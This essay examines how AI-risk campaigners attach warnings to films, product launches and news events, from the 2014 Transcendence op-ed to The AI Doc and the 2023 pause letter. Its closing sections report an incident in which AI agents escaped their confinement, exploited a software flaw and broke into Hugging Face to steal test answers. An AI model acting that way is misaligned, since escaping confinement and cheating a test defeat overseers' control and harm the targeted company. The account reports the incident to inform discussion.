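# Piggybacking on Media Events to Communicate AI Risk

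## What it means to attach a warning to a media event

Piggybacking on a media event means attaching a message to something that other people created and the public is already watching, in order to reach its audience. Health charities do this when a celebrity announces an illness, and climate campaigners do it during heatwaves. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have done it with films, product launches and news stories. They fear that developers will build machines more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. They use the term existential risk for the worst outcome, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree about whether audiences reached this way come to understand that risk better or mostly absorb the event's sensational picture of it.

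### The Transcendence article of 2014

In April 2014 Warner Bros. released *Transcendence*, a thriller in which Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose wife uploads his mind to a quantum computer. The same month, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a short opinion piece in the Huffington Post, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from out-computing a human brain, that such a machine could repeatedly improve its own design, and that its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

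On 1 May the piece ran again in Britain, as The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The edits to the text were trivial: a film that "debuts this weekend" was now "playing in cinemas", and a "text message" from an alien civilisation became just a message. The headline changed far more. It began with Hawking's name, then mentioned the film, and ended with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The Huffington Post headline had mentioned neither Hawking nor the film, although its first word looks like a pun on the film's title.

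*Transcendence* gave the authors a news peg, which is a current event that gives a journalist a reason to run a story now. They needed one because their central argument was 49 years old. They credited it to the mathematician Irving Good, who had made it in 1965. The film also gave them a share of the publicity that the studio had paid for. It flopped, opening fourth at the North American box office, so the article probably owed more to the trailers and the famous names than to people who had bought tickets. Finally, the film gave them a picture to argue against. Their opening sentences granted that a blockbuster made it tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" and called this a mistake. Later they warned that a real transition "might play out differently from in the movie".

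Writers who picked up The Independent's version heavily emphasized celebrity and film. The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could Be Worst Mistake in History* mentioned Depp's film in the same headline and quoted Depp's character before the scientists. Neatorama's blog post *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014) described Hawking as "terrified," a word that doesn't appear in the scientists' article. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* began as a straight report, but its writer, who had not seen the film, soon turned to a critic's remarks about it. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* is the oddest case. The four scientists had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as one sign of how much money was flowing into AI, but the headline made Siri the threat. That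 distortion started from one of the article's factual examples, so the film doesn't explain everything headline writers did.

Notices of the Huffington Post version were drier. MIT News summarised it as a call to spend more on investigating the benefits and risks of AI, and left the film out. So did *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, a notice from the Stop Killer Robots campaign against autonomous weapons, picked out the lines that mentioned such weapons and used them to support the campaign.

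The comparison suggests that the film in the headline made the coverage sillier, but it cannot establish this. The Independent added Hawking's name and the film at the same time, so either could have drawn the sensational write-ups. The two outlets also had different readers, and by 1 May the film had been out for almost two weeks. The sober notices came from institutions with their own reasons for sobriety, since two of the authors worked at MIT and three advised the Cambridge centre. Science fiction also entered the coverage of the version with the plainer headline, when one blogger reposted the Huffington Post text as *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The comparison also covers only what writers did with the article, not what their readers learned.

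### Where piggybacking begins and ends

The *Transcendence* article counts as piggybacking because somebody else made the film, paid for it and chose its release date. Campaigners can also create their own event. In 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones. Campaigners who piggyback on someone else's film don't have to find an audience, but they give up control over how the risk is depicted. Russell seems well aware of this drawback. According to the journalist Danny Fortson, he refuses interviews until the outlet agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator.

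Another technique is to place a message inside a drama, for example by persuading the writers of a series to include a character who has a disease and seeks treatment. Viewers then get the message as part of the story and may never notice the campaign. Piggybacking leaves the story unchanged and adds separate commentary, which viewers may not see. Evidence that a well-designed storyline teaches people something is therefore weak evidence that an opinion piece about someone else's storyline will do the same.

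In everyday use, a media event is anything that draws wide coverage for a limited time, and this is the sense that matters to campaigners. Scholars of television have used the term much more narrowly. In *Media Events*, Dayan and Katz (1992) reserved it for ceremonial occasions that broadcasters plan in advance, transmit live and treat with reverence, while a huge audience feels almost obliged to watch. They included President Kennedy's funeral but not his assassination, or the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which they called a great news event. No cinema release would meet their definition.

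Critics objected to the narrow definition, and Katz came to agree with them in part. In *No More Peace!*, Katz and Liebes (2007) accepted that shocking news belonged in the theory alongside ceremony. They distinguished the two mainly by preplanning and, more fundamentally, by who is in control. Organisers and broadcasters stage a ceremony together, whereas the authorities do not control a disaster.

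Preplanning matters just as much to someone with a warning to deliver. Studios announce films months ahead and companies advertise product launches in advance, so a campaigner has time to draft an article, line up eminent signatories and check the claims. Science Friday, an American radio programme, had time to recruit scientists to review the science of *Transcendence*. Accidents and leaks are unscheduled, so a campaigner who wants to use one must write quickly while the facts are still coming in, because the teachable moment, the limited period around an event when people look for more information on its subject, may be short.

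The essay *Accidents, Scandals, and Routines* describes news as the work of people trying to shape what others experience. On that view, a film release or product launch reaches the public in the form its promoters chose, with a picture of AI that helps sell tickets or software. An accident has no such promoter, which is some compensation for anyone attaching a warning to it. The people responsible would usually prefer silence, and what comes out may embarrass them.

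Events also differ in whether they are fact or fiction. A film about a runaway machine can at most help an audience imagine one, and is not evidence that machines can run away. It also makes the warning easy for sceptics to dismiss, which is why Hawking and his co-authors responded to the charge of "mere science fiction" first. A real malfunction is evidence of something. A documentary such as *The AI Doc* is weaker evidence, but it makes claims that viewers can check. Factual events can still mislead. A fault in a current product may have little to do with the loss of control that campaigners fear, so a writer who presents it as an early sign of that danger has to argue for the connection.

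### Agendas and frames

Communication researchers use two concepts to describe how coverage affects an audience, and the dispute over piggybacking is largely about how the two interact. One is agenda-setting, the idea that coverage affects what people think about. In *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) proposed that readers judge an issue's importance partly by how much space it gets and where it appears. They studied voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and found that the issues these voters named as most important closely matched the previous month's news coverage.

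In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 studies of the effect published since then. Most comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's found a correlation of +0.50 or higher, where +1 would be a perfect match. These correlations alone do not prove that coverage causes public worry, because real events can drive both, but McCombs also cites controlled laboratory experiments with similar results.

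People take their priorities from the news mainly when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it, which McCombs calls a need for orientation. The correlation between people's priorities and those of newspapers was +0.68 among people with a high need and +0.29 among those with a low need. Months of saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not sway American opinion of the president's performance, because most people thought the affair irrelevant to it. Superintelligent machines must have seemed remote to many newspaper readers in 2014, so a burst of coverage would probably have had little effect on them.

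The other concept is framing, which concerns how people think about an issue once it has their attention. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, though what is left out can matter as much as what is included.

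*Transcendence* and the article about it use quite different frames. In the film, the problem is one man's uploaded mind, which has grown very powerful, and the cause is his wife's refusal to let him die. The moral verdict is ambiguous because he turns out to have acted from love. The remedy is a computer virus that destroys him and also brings down the world's technology. In the article, the problem is a machine that people may be unable to control, the causes are an investment race and a shortage of research, the fault is complacency, and the remedy is to study the problem in time. A reader who came to the article for the film had to switch frames within about six paragraphs.

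McCombs argues that agenda-setting and framing overlap. Coverage influences which subjects people think are important, and also which features of those subjects. If that is right, an event that raises AI on the public agenda will also tend to raise the features of AI it emphasizes. The campaigner is betting that commentary alongside the event can replace those features with better ones.

### What a campaign can change, and how to find out

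A campaigner who reports success may mean any of four outcomes. Awareness means having heard of a risk, or of a story about it. Understanding means being able to say correctly how the risk arises, how likely it is or what would reduce it. Concern is how worried people say they are. Action is what they then do, such as writing to a legislator, giving money or changing their research topic.

A warning can raise awareness or concern without improving understanding or leading to action. Someone who saw only TechRadar's headline would have learned that Hawking was worried about AI and might have become a little more concerned, but would also have picked up a mistaken idea about Siri. A campaign can also leave its audience less convinced, worse informed or less willing to act than before. Action is particularly hard to assess in the *Transcendence* case, because Hawking and his co-authors urged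 everyone to ask "what we can do now" but gave ordinary readers nothing specific to do.

Researchers commonly measure such changes in two ways. In the first, a pre-post study, they ask people the same questions before and after they see something, for instance on the way into a cinema and again on the way out. This can show how much individual viewers changed and on which questions, using a real event and a real audience. It is weaker evidence of what caused the change, because other news may break between the two interviews and the first questionnaire may itself set people thinking. Ticket buyers may also be unusually interested in the subject, so their reactions may not be typical. Comparing them with a similar group who did not see the film removes some of these doubts.

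In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the messages. Entman describes a famous demonstration of how much wording can matter, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. The method's weakness is that it is artificial. Participants read what the researcher puts in front of them and usually answer within minutes, so the results reveal little about who would have noticed the message in ordinary life or how long its effect would last.

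A survey experiment could answer part of what the two versions of the 2014 article leave open. Researchers would show readers the same text under one of four randomly assigned headlines, mentioning Hawking, *Transcendence*, both, or neither, and then ask them what the warning was about. Comparing the answers would separate the effect of Hawking's name from that of the film. The experiment would not show how many people read the article only because the film was in the headline, and those extra readers are the main benefit a campaigner hopes for from a news peg.

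## The case for using films

People who favour using films point to those extra readers, and believe that written argument has already reached most of the people it will ever reach. In 2025 a contributor to an online forum for people worried about AI complained that most of the public knew of extinction by AI only as a *Terminator* story and dismissed it, worrying instead about deepfakes, personal data, biased algorithms and jobs. The contributor wrote that the people trying to correct this mostly wrote theory for one another, and that nobody outside that circle would change their mind after reading an essay on instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and resisting shutdown would be useful to machines with quite different goals. The contributor had seen outsiders show real fear only after a warning briefly went viral in the mainstream press.

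Supporters also think a film could help people imagine rapid technological change. Someone can read that the next ten years may bring a century's worth of progress and feel nothing, because nothing in their own life has resembled it. The same contributor blamed a poor grasp of exponential growth, as with covid, and normalcy bias, the assumption that life will go on much as it does now. A two-hour film can follow one family from the present day to the point where that assumption fails. Another contributor wanted such a film to begin with the world as it is, move on to developments likely to arrive soon, and only then escalate. Viewers would then remember the film when the early developments came true. If the early predictions failed, however, viewers would have a reason to discount the later ones.

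The other advantages are practical. A film's release gives campaigners a date to plan around, and the studio pays for trailers, posters and interviews with the stars on a scale that no AI safety group could afford. Supporters can also help easily, because inviting a friend to the cinema takes much less nerve than asking them to read a paper about machine control.

### *The AI Doc* in cinemas

Supporters had a chance to try all of this in 2026 with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, whose earlier documentary *Navalny* won an Oscar. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January, and Focus Features opened it in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher was about to become a father, and in the film he asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google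 DeepMind, researchers who expect catastrophe, and critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who have long objected to talk of catastrophe. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*, a report on a campus screening, describes answers ranging from an enthusiastic yes to a warning that AI "is the last mistake humans will ever get to make".

Reviewers mostly liked it. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86 per cent of 57 reviews as positive, but Metacritic's average score was only 65 out of 100.

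Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone, saw the film as a rare opportunity. Two of them had given interviews for it, but MIRI had no part in making it. Shortly before the release, MIRI staff told supporters that the film could do as much to alert policymakers and the public as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, particularly if it sold a lot of tickets. They asked people to buy seats for the opening weekend, bring friends and relatives, and consider hiring a whole cinema. The producers had a contact form for anyone who wanted to hire one, and MIRI offered to help, possibly with money.

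They stressed the opening weekend because cinema managers decide each week which films to keep showing, and recent takings are their best guide. If the first weekend went well, more cinemas would book the film and those already showing it would keep it longer. The chances of a release abroad would also improve. People with no connection to MIRI would then come across it. A ticket bought on the first Friday was therefore supposed to do more good than one bought a fortnight later. The staff had seen something similar happen with the book, which they thought would not have become a *New York Times* bestseller without supporters' help.

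The film opened in 786 cinemas. The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, a page of box-office records, puts its first weekend at $646,020, or about $822 per cinema, which made it the twelfth most popular film in the country. If a ticket cost about $12, the average cinema sold fewer than 70 in three days. Takings fell by 61 per cent the next weekend. By 9 April the total was $1,271,825, or a little over 100,000 tickets at the same assumed price. The film stayed in 786 cinemas in its second week and never played in more, so it did not get the extra screens that MIRI's staff had hoped for. Universal released it for home viewing on 14 April, only eighteen days after it opened.

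Documentaries occasionally sell many tickets. Fuster (2026) reported in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years* that another documentary took $15 million in its opening weekend that October, about 23 times what *The AI Doc* took.

Despite the poor result, the appeal may have sold some tickets, and the opening might have been even smaller without it. According to The Numbers' daily figures, the film took more on its first Friday than on the Saturday, and 78 per cent less on its second Friday than on its first. This is weak evidence that a committed core of viewers all went at once. But distributors usually add Thursday previews to the Friday figure, which would produce much the same pattern.

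Takings are in any case a poor measure of outreach. The appeal went mainly to people who already shared MIRI's fears, so if they went alone, the campaign paid for seats and reached nobody new. When a supporter hired a cinema and only half filled it, the takings also included the empty seats. The gain came from the friends and relatives whom supporters brought, but they cannot be identified from box-office records. Organisers of hired screenings could have identified them cheaply with a short survey of everyone in the room before and after the film.

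### A campaign for people who had seen it

MIRI's appeal aimed to get people to see the film, while the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises how technology companies design and release their products, worked on what viewers might do afterwards. The Center has closer ties to the film than MIRI does, because three of its co-founders, Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, appear in it. Visitors to the campaign page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, can download a discussion guide and a policy report, *The AI Roadmap*, or join what the Center calls the Human Movement. The page lists 17 allied organisations, ranging from the Center for AI Safety to children's advocates and engaged Buddhists.

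The Center's suggestions are more concrete than anything the *Transcendence* article offered, but they are only loosely connected to existential risk. The Center groups its demands under seven principles. AI companies should test their products before release, accept legal liability for harm, and not design systems to imitate people. AI should not destroy meaningful work, erode rights or concentrate power. The remaining principle, internationally agreed limits, sounds closest to MIRI's concern, but the Center justifies it by the danger that people will use AI to surveil, manipulate and destabilise, and does not mention machines escaping control.

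The two organisations used one film to support different messages. A viewer could join the movement and campaign for a liability law without being able to explain how a machine might escape human control. The Center could reasonably count that person as a success. MIRI's staff would presumably be less satisfied, although the viewer might also support rules MIRI wants.

Local hosts can move the message even further from the one MIRI had in mind. The organiser of the Dartmouth College screening on 28 May chose the film because it would start a discussion, according to the college. The screening drew a good crowd, and five academics discussed the film afterwards. They thought it fed the hype that benefits AI companies, and they turned the conversation to inequality and to human responsibility for what companies build. When a student asked what practical steps new graduates could take, one panellist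 worried that chatbots were replacing conversation and urged students to build strong relationships with other people.

The Center does not report on its page how many people downloaded the guide or joined the movement. Even good figures would not show how many of these people already supported the movement's aims before the film.

### Streaming, and the example of *The Social Dilemma*

After its cinema run, the film went to the streaming service Peacock and then, by mid-September, to Netflix. On 15 September, the Center for Humane Technology told supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film conveniently. It asked each supporter to share the film with five others or host a screening, and hoped for "massive public pressure" that would change law, culture and companies' incentives.

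The Center's figure of hundreds of millions is the number of people who could watch the film, and it is a poor guide to how many did. One of the first people to comment on the announcement, writing from Australia, had no Netflix account and could not find the film anywhere else. Still, streaming removes the main obstacle of the cinema release, since a curious subscriber gives up only an evening. If one in a thousand of the people the Center had in mind watched to the end, the film would have gained at least as many viewers as it had in cinemas. Netflix has published viewing totals for much of its catalogue since 2023, so a rough count may eventually be possible.

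The Netflix release also gave the film's makers a second round of publicity. On 8 October, more than six months after the opening, Roher and Harris discussed the film on an American news programme. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) introduced the interview by mentioning AI-driven hacks that had happened since the release, so by then real events were giving journalists a reason to cover the film. Roher talked about being "really scared". Harris described AI development as an arms race that would change once "the fear of all of us losing" became greater than each competitor's fear of losing to the others.

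Harris's remark implies that a film like this could matter mainly by making viewers afraid. But viewers who come away afraid that China or a rival company will win have become more concerned about AI in a way that speeds up the race. For the film to have the effect Harris describes, viewers must understand why winning would not protect the winner. Neither the September announcement nor the campaign page includes a survey of viewers, so the Center offers no evidence there about which fear they came away with.

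The Center had been through a similar release before. Harris was the most prominent interviewee in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media that also premiered at Sundance and came to Netflix in September 2020. The Center still lists it among its main resources. Governments and parents have put much more pressure on social media companies since then, and anyone who credits the film for that would see *The AI Doc* as an obvious successor.

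It is hard to say how much credit the film deserves. It came out two years after public anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A year after its release, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research. With that timing, the film would look influential even if it had changed few minds. Only a long-running comparison of viewers with similar non-viewers could have isolated its effect.

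The comparison may also make AI campaigners' prospects look better than they are. People who watched *The Social Dilemma* had usually been on social media that same day and could check its claims about compulsive scrolling against their own habits. Viewers of *The AI Doc* can't check claims about human extinction that way, so they have to decide which experts to trust, and the experts in the film flatly disagree.

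### Films that campaigners made, or wished they had

Advocates can best control how a film portrays AI by making it themselves, as Russell and the Future of Life Institute did with *Slaughterbots*. They timed its release for November 2017, when diplomats were gathering in Geneva for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, and campaigners showed it at an event there. It opens with an executive demonstrating a palm-sized drone at what looks like a product launch, followed by news reports of massacres. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technologies involved already exist and asks for action to prevent such weapons.

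The film drew more than two million views online and substantial press coverage. The diplomats agreed to continue talks the following year, though they might well have done so without it. The film's design was unusually clear, with a defined danger, a named remedy and an audience that had the power to adopt it. Those advantages came partly from the subject, since a drone that kills on its owner's orders is easy to film and a treaty is an obvious response. It is harder to show a machine that slowly stops obeying anyone, and campaigners disagree about what governments should do about it.

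The 2025 forum contributor wanted to try anyway, with a blockbuster that builds slowly to the destruction of humanity. The model was *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched in 1983. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him depressed, and the film's admirers think it helped turn him towards arms control. But he also wrote there that the United States had to do all it could to keep a deterrent, which was his existing policy, so the film may have strengthened views he already held.

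People responded to the proposal in a friendly way but raised difficulties. One recalled hearing that the field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had about $150 million to spend in total, and doubted that anyone could spare enough for a film. *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI with no giant robots or ruined cities, cost $40 million, more than a quarter of that sum. Another pointed out that Hollywood was already developing at least two thrillers about AI going wrong, one with the director Joe Wright. Encouraging people in the industry would cost far less than making a rival film.

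The plot was as much of a problem as the money. A third participant imagined a story in which a character relives the same years again and again, trying technical research, then protest, then politics, and nearly always ending up at the same disaster. The repetition would show that the danger does not depend on one villain or one mistake, which a single storyline cannot do. The story also required the audience to understand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone pushes hard to maximise it. The participant could not think of an everyday name for this, and another had the same problem when explaining the idea at work. The original contributor said they were unsure about the whole scheme.

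Four years earlier, members of another forum had considered the cheaper idea of adding a few facts to someone else's blockbuster. The trailer had just appeared for *Don't Look Up*, a film about two astronomers who cannot get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. One member suggested following the final impact with a caption that put the real chance of extinction by an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. The philosopher Toby Ord would then read out larger risks from his book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten. A second member thought that having an academic read a table aloud went too far, and proposed a short closing caption with a web address instead.

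For improving viewers' understanding, the caption was the best idea that either forum produced. It would have told a mass audience how likely the danger was, correcting the film's most misleading suggestion when viewers were most affected. One participant worried that the film could give a false impression of how likely an impact was and how it compared with other threats. Another feared that a crude version would make serious concerns look silly, as the *Terminator* films had done for AI. But nobody in the discussion had a way to reach the filmmakers, and the film came out without the caption. One participant thought the group was short of good contacts in Hollywood and, even more, of sound judgement about whether to approach filmmakers at all.

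### *Oppenheimer* and *Artificial*

Campaigners cannot change a film, but its subject may invite a useful comparison with AI. *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's drama about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, reached cinemas in July 2023. The film has no AI in it, but Nolan said in interviews that AI researchers were living through their own "Oppenheimer moment". That July, the Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which armed forces hand nuclear decisions to AI. The following March, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger of nuclear war, used the Academy Awards to publicise an open letter from actors and other well-known people.

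*Oppenheimer* suited both groups because it depicts real events, which are harder to dismiss as science fiction. It also put a scientist's doubts about his own invention at the centre of the story. The campaigns' effect is almost impossible to isolate because people had plenty of other reasons to think about dangerous inventions that summer. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction only weeks before the film opened, and ChatGPT was less than a year old.

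*Artificial* is much closer to the subject. Luca Guadagnino's film tells the story of OpenAI, with Andrew Garfield as its chief executive, Sam Altman. It is due out in America on Christmas Day 2026 (Heath, 2026, *New 'Artificial' trailer*) and in Britain and Ireland on 22 January 2027 (Hibbs, 2026, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*). A campaigner could use both release dates.

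The film has already had more free publicity than most because Amazon MGM Studios gave it up when it was nearly finished. Hajdari (2026), in *'Bruising' film about OpenAI picked up by indie studio after Amazon snub*, noted that this followed Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, blamed that relationship outright. But The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* reported that some insiders suspected pressure while others thought the film had disappointed possible buyers. The independent distributor Neon bought it and took it to the New York Film Festival in October.

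Bogen, who saw it there, took it as a warning about AI, but largely about ambition. In this account, Altman and Elon Musk are hungry for power and profit, and AI takes their pursuit of a goal further by removing hesitation and compassion. The hero is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who struggles almost alone to stop what is coming. The teaser gives a similar impression. The A.V. Club described Garfield's Altman walking past automatic weapons and promising that "countries will fall", and compared him to a Bond villain.

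A campaigner could use that. The film is about a real company and real people, and competition between companies is a large part of the case that AI safety groups make. But the film suggests that the danger comes from a scheming executive, and viewers may conclude that a better executive would remove it. People at MIRI think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine, however decent the person in charge, so an article timed to the release would have to argue against the film on that point. *Transcendence* put Hawking and his co-authors in a similar position.

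It is unclear whether any AI safety group will campaign around *Artificial*, or how many people will see it. In *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'*, Chitwood (2026) took the October failure of a drama about Facebook as a sign that audiences may not want films about technology bosses. Weak ticket sales would matter less to a campaigner than to Neon. *Transcendence* also flopped, but newspapers still ran the article.

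Film-makers are also getting faster, which weakens the distinction between scheduled films and unscheduled news. Focus Features bought *The AI Doc* in October 2024, seventeen months before audiences could see it, and AI changed a lot in the meantime. Netflix now makes short documentaries, called Instadocs, about stories that are still in the news. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes one released on 12 October, about three months after AI agents created by OpenAI researchers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The film includes interviews with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also appears in *The AI Doc*, and Ryan Greenblatt of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and investigated the attack.

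For someone who wants to explain loss of control, this is better material than any thriller, because the agents actually escaped the environment where researchers had confined them. The producers based the agents' conversations on METR's report, but they had to decide how the agents should sound, and they used AI tools to generate a voice for each one. The agents had written with exclamation marks and emotional words, and the showrunner, Steve Yaccino, told Pozirekides that the team wanted the voices to capture that. Even so, a viewer who hears excited voices plotting together may easily picture a gang of resentful machines. METR's researchers would have to explain separately what the agents' behaviour does and does not reveal about their aims.

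## The case for speaking up when AI is in the news

Campaigners were using the Hugging Face attack within days of its disclosure, long before Netflix's film about it came out. A real incident is evidence of danger, so they did not have to persuade anyone that such an attack could happen. A product launch is weaker evidence, since a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. But it shows how fast the technology is moving, and the company usually publishes test results that critics can quote.

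Journalists covering such events also need comment from outside the company, often within hours. If nobody explains the safety issue to them, they will probably write about something else. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gives the example of Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023 and who returned within days. Wilson complains that the press treated the episode as a corporate drama and paid little attention to safety. Campaigners may have found it hard to change that coverage, because the board said so little about its reasons that outsiders had few facts to explain.

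Existential risk gets little news coverage by default. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles about harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 per cent mentioned existential risk, while 51 per cent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception. The model made many sorting errors, but they are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Coverage of existential risk was this low even though the period included the two most famous public warnings about AI.

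A real event also gives campaigners someone specific to address. Hawking and his co-authors could only direct their 2014 warning at people in general, but after a launch, campaigners can ask a specific company for a specific decision. In June 2025, about 60 supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring and published safety information only weeks later. The protesters accused the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. PauseAI had also protested around the Paris AI summit in February, but its complaint against Google was easier to judge because anyone could compare the promise with the dates of the release and the safety information.

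### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

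"Pause Giant AI Experiments" took much of its evidence from the launch of GPT-4. It cited OpenAI's technical report and an interview from launch week in which Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared". It also quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the leading AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several campaigning organisations. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, MIRI's Nate Soares, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and the director of *The Social Dilemma*. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

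The signatories did not all fear the same thing. The letter asked whether to let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, as well as whether to risk losing control of civilisation. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, interviewed some of the early signatories and found that relatively few were worried mainly about extinction and many did not expect a pause to happen. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many experts shared the institute's worst fears.

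The letter was widely covered. A forum post about it, *FLI open letter*, listed reports by the *New York Times*, the BBC, the *Washington Post*, *Time* and four American television networks. *Fortune*'s report began with Musk and Wozniak, much as headlines in 2014 had begun with Hawking. The letter reached the press two weeks after GPT-4's launch, long after reporters needed a quick comment on it, so the famous names probably mattered more than speed in getting coverage.

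Someone shared the Future of Life Institute's open letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny signing it. The institute admitted the problem in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, and said it had improved its checks.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) described the six months that followed as "more like a firing gun". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Tegmark, the institute's president, said that September that he had wanted to make it socially acceptable to voice such fears.

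In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said its letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It listed what had happened since, including congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were making headlines throughout those months, and politicians might have acted without the letter. The institute's better example of the letter's influence was UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, which used the letter to urge governments to move faster on the agency's own AI ethics principles.

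### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May, two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Its 22 words called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was not a response to a launch or accident. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it, and O'Brien covered it for the Associated Press.

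The signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran two of the companies that the Future of Life Institute had asked to stop training. They could sign because the statement mentioned no pause, law or deadline and so committed them to nothing. This also left sympathetic readers with nothing to demand of them afterwards.

The statement shows that a warning can get coverage without being tied to a news event if the people signing it are newsworthy. Its organisers still benefited from earlier events, and the same sentence might have gone almost unnoticed two years before. GPT-4 had kept AI in the headlines all spring, and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known signatory, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

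The extinction statement explained the risk less fully than the pause letter, which at least explained that developers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control" what they were building. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the statement compared only the priority that each danger deserved. No film or product launch was involved, so this distortion came from the organisers themselves.

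### The disclosures of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the two models involved reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke in to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

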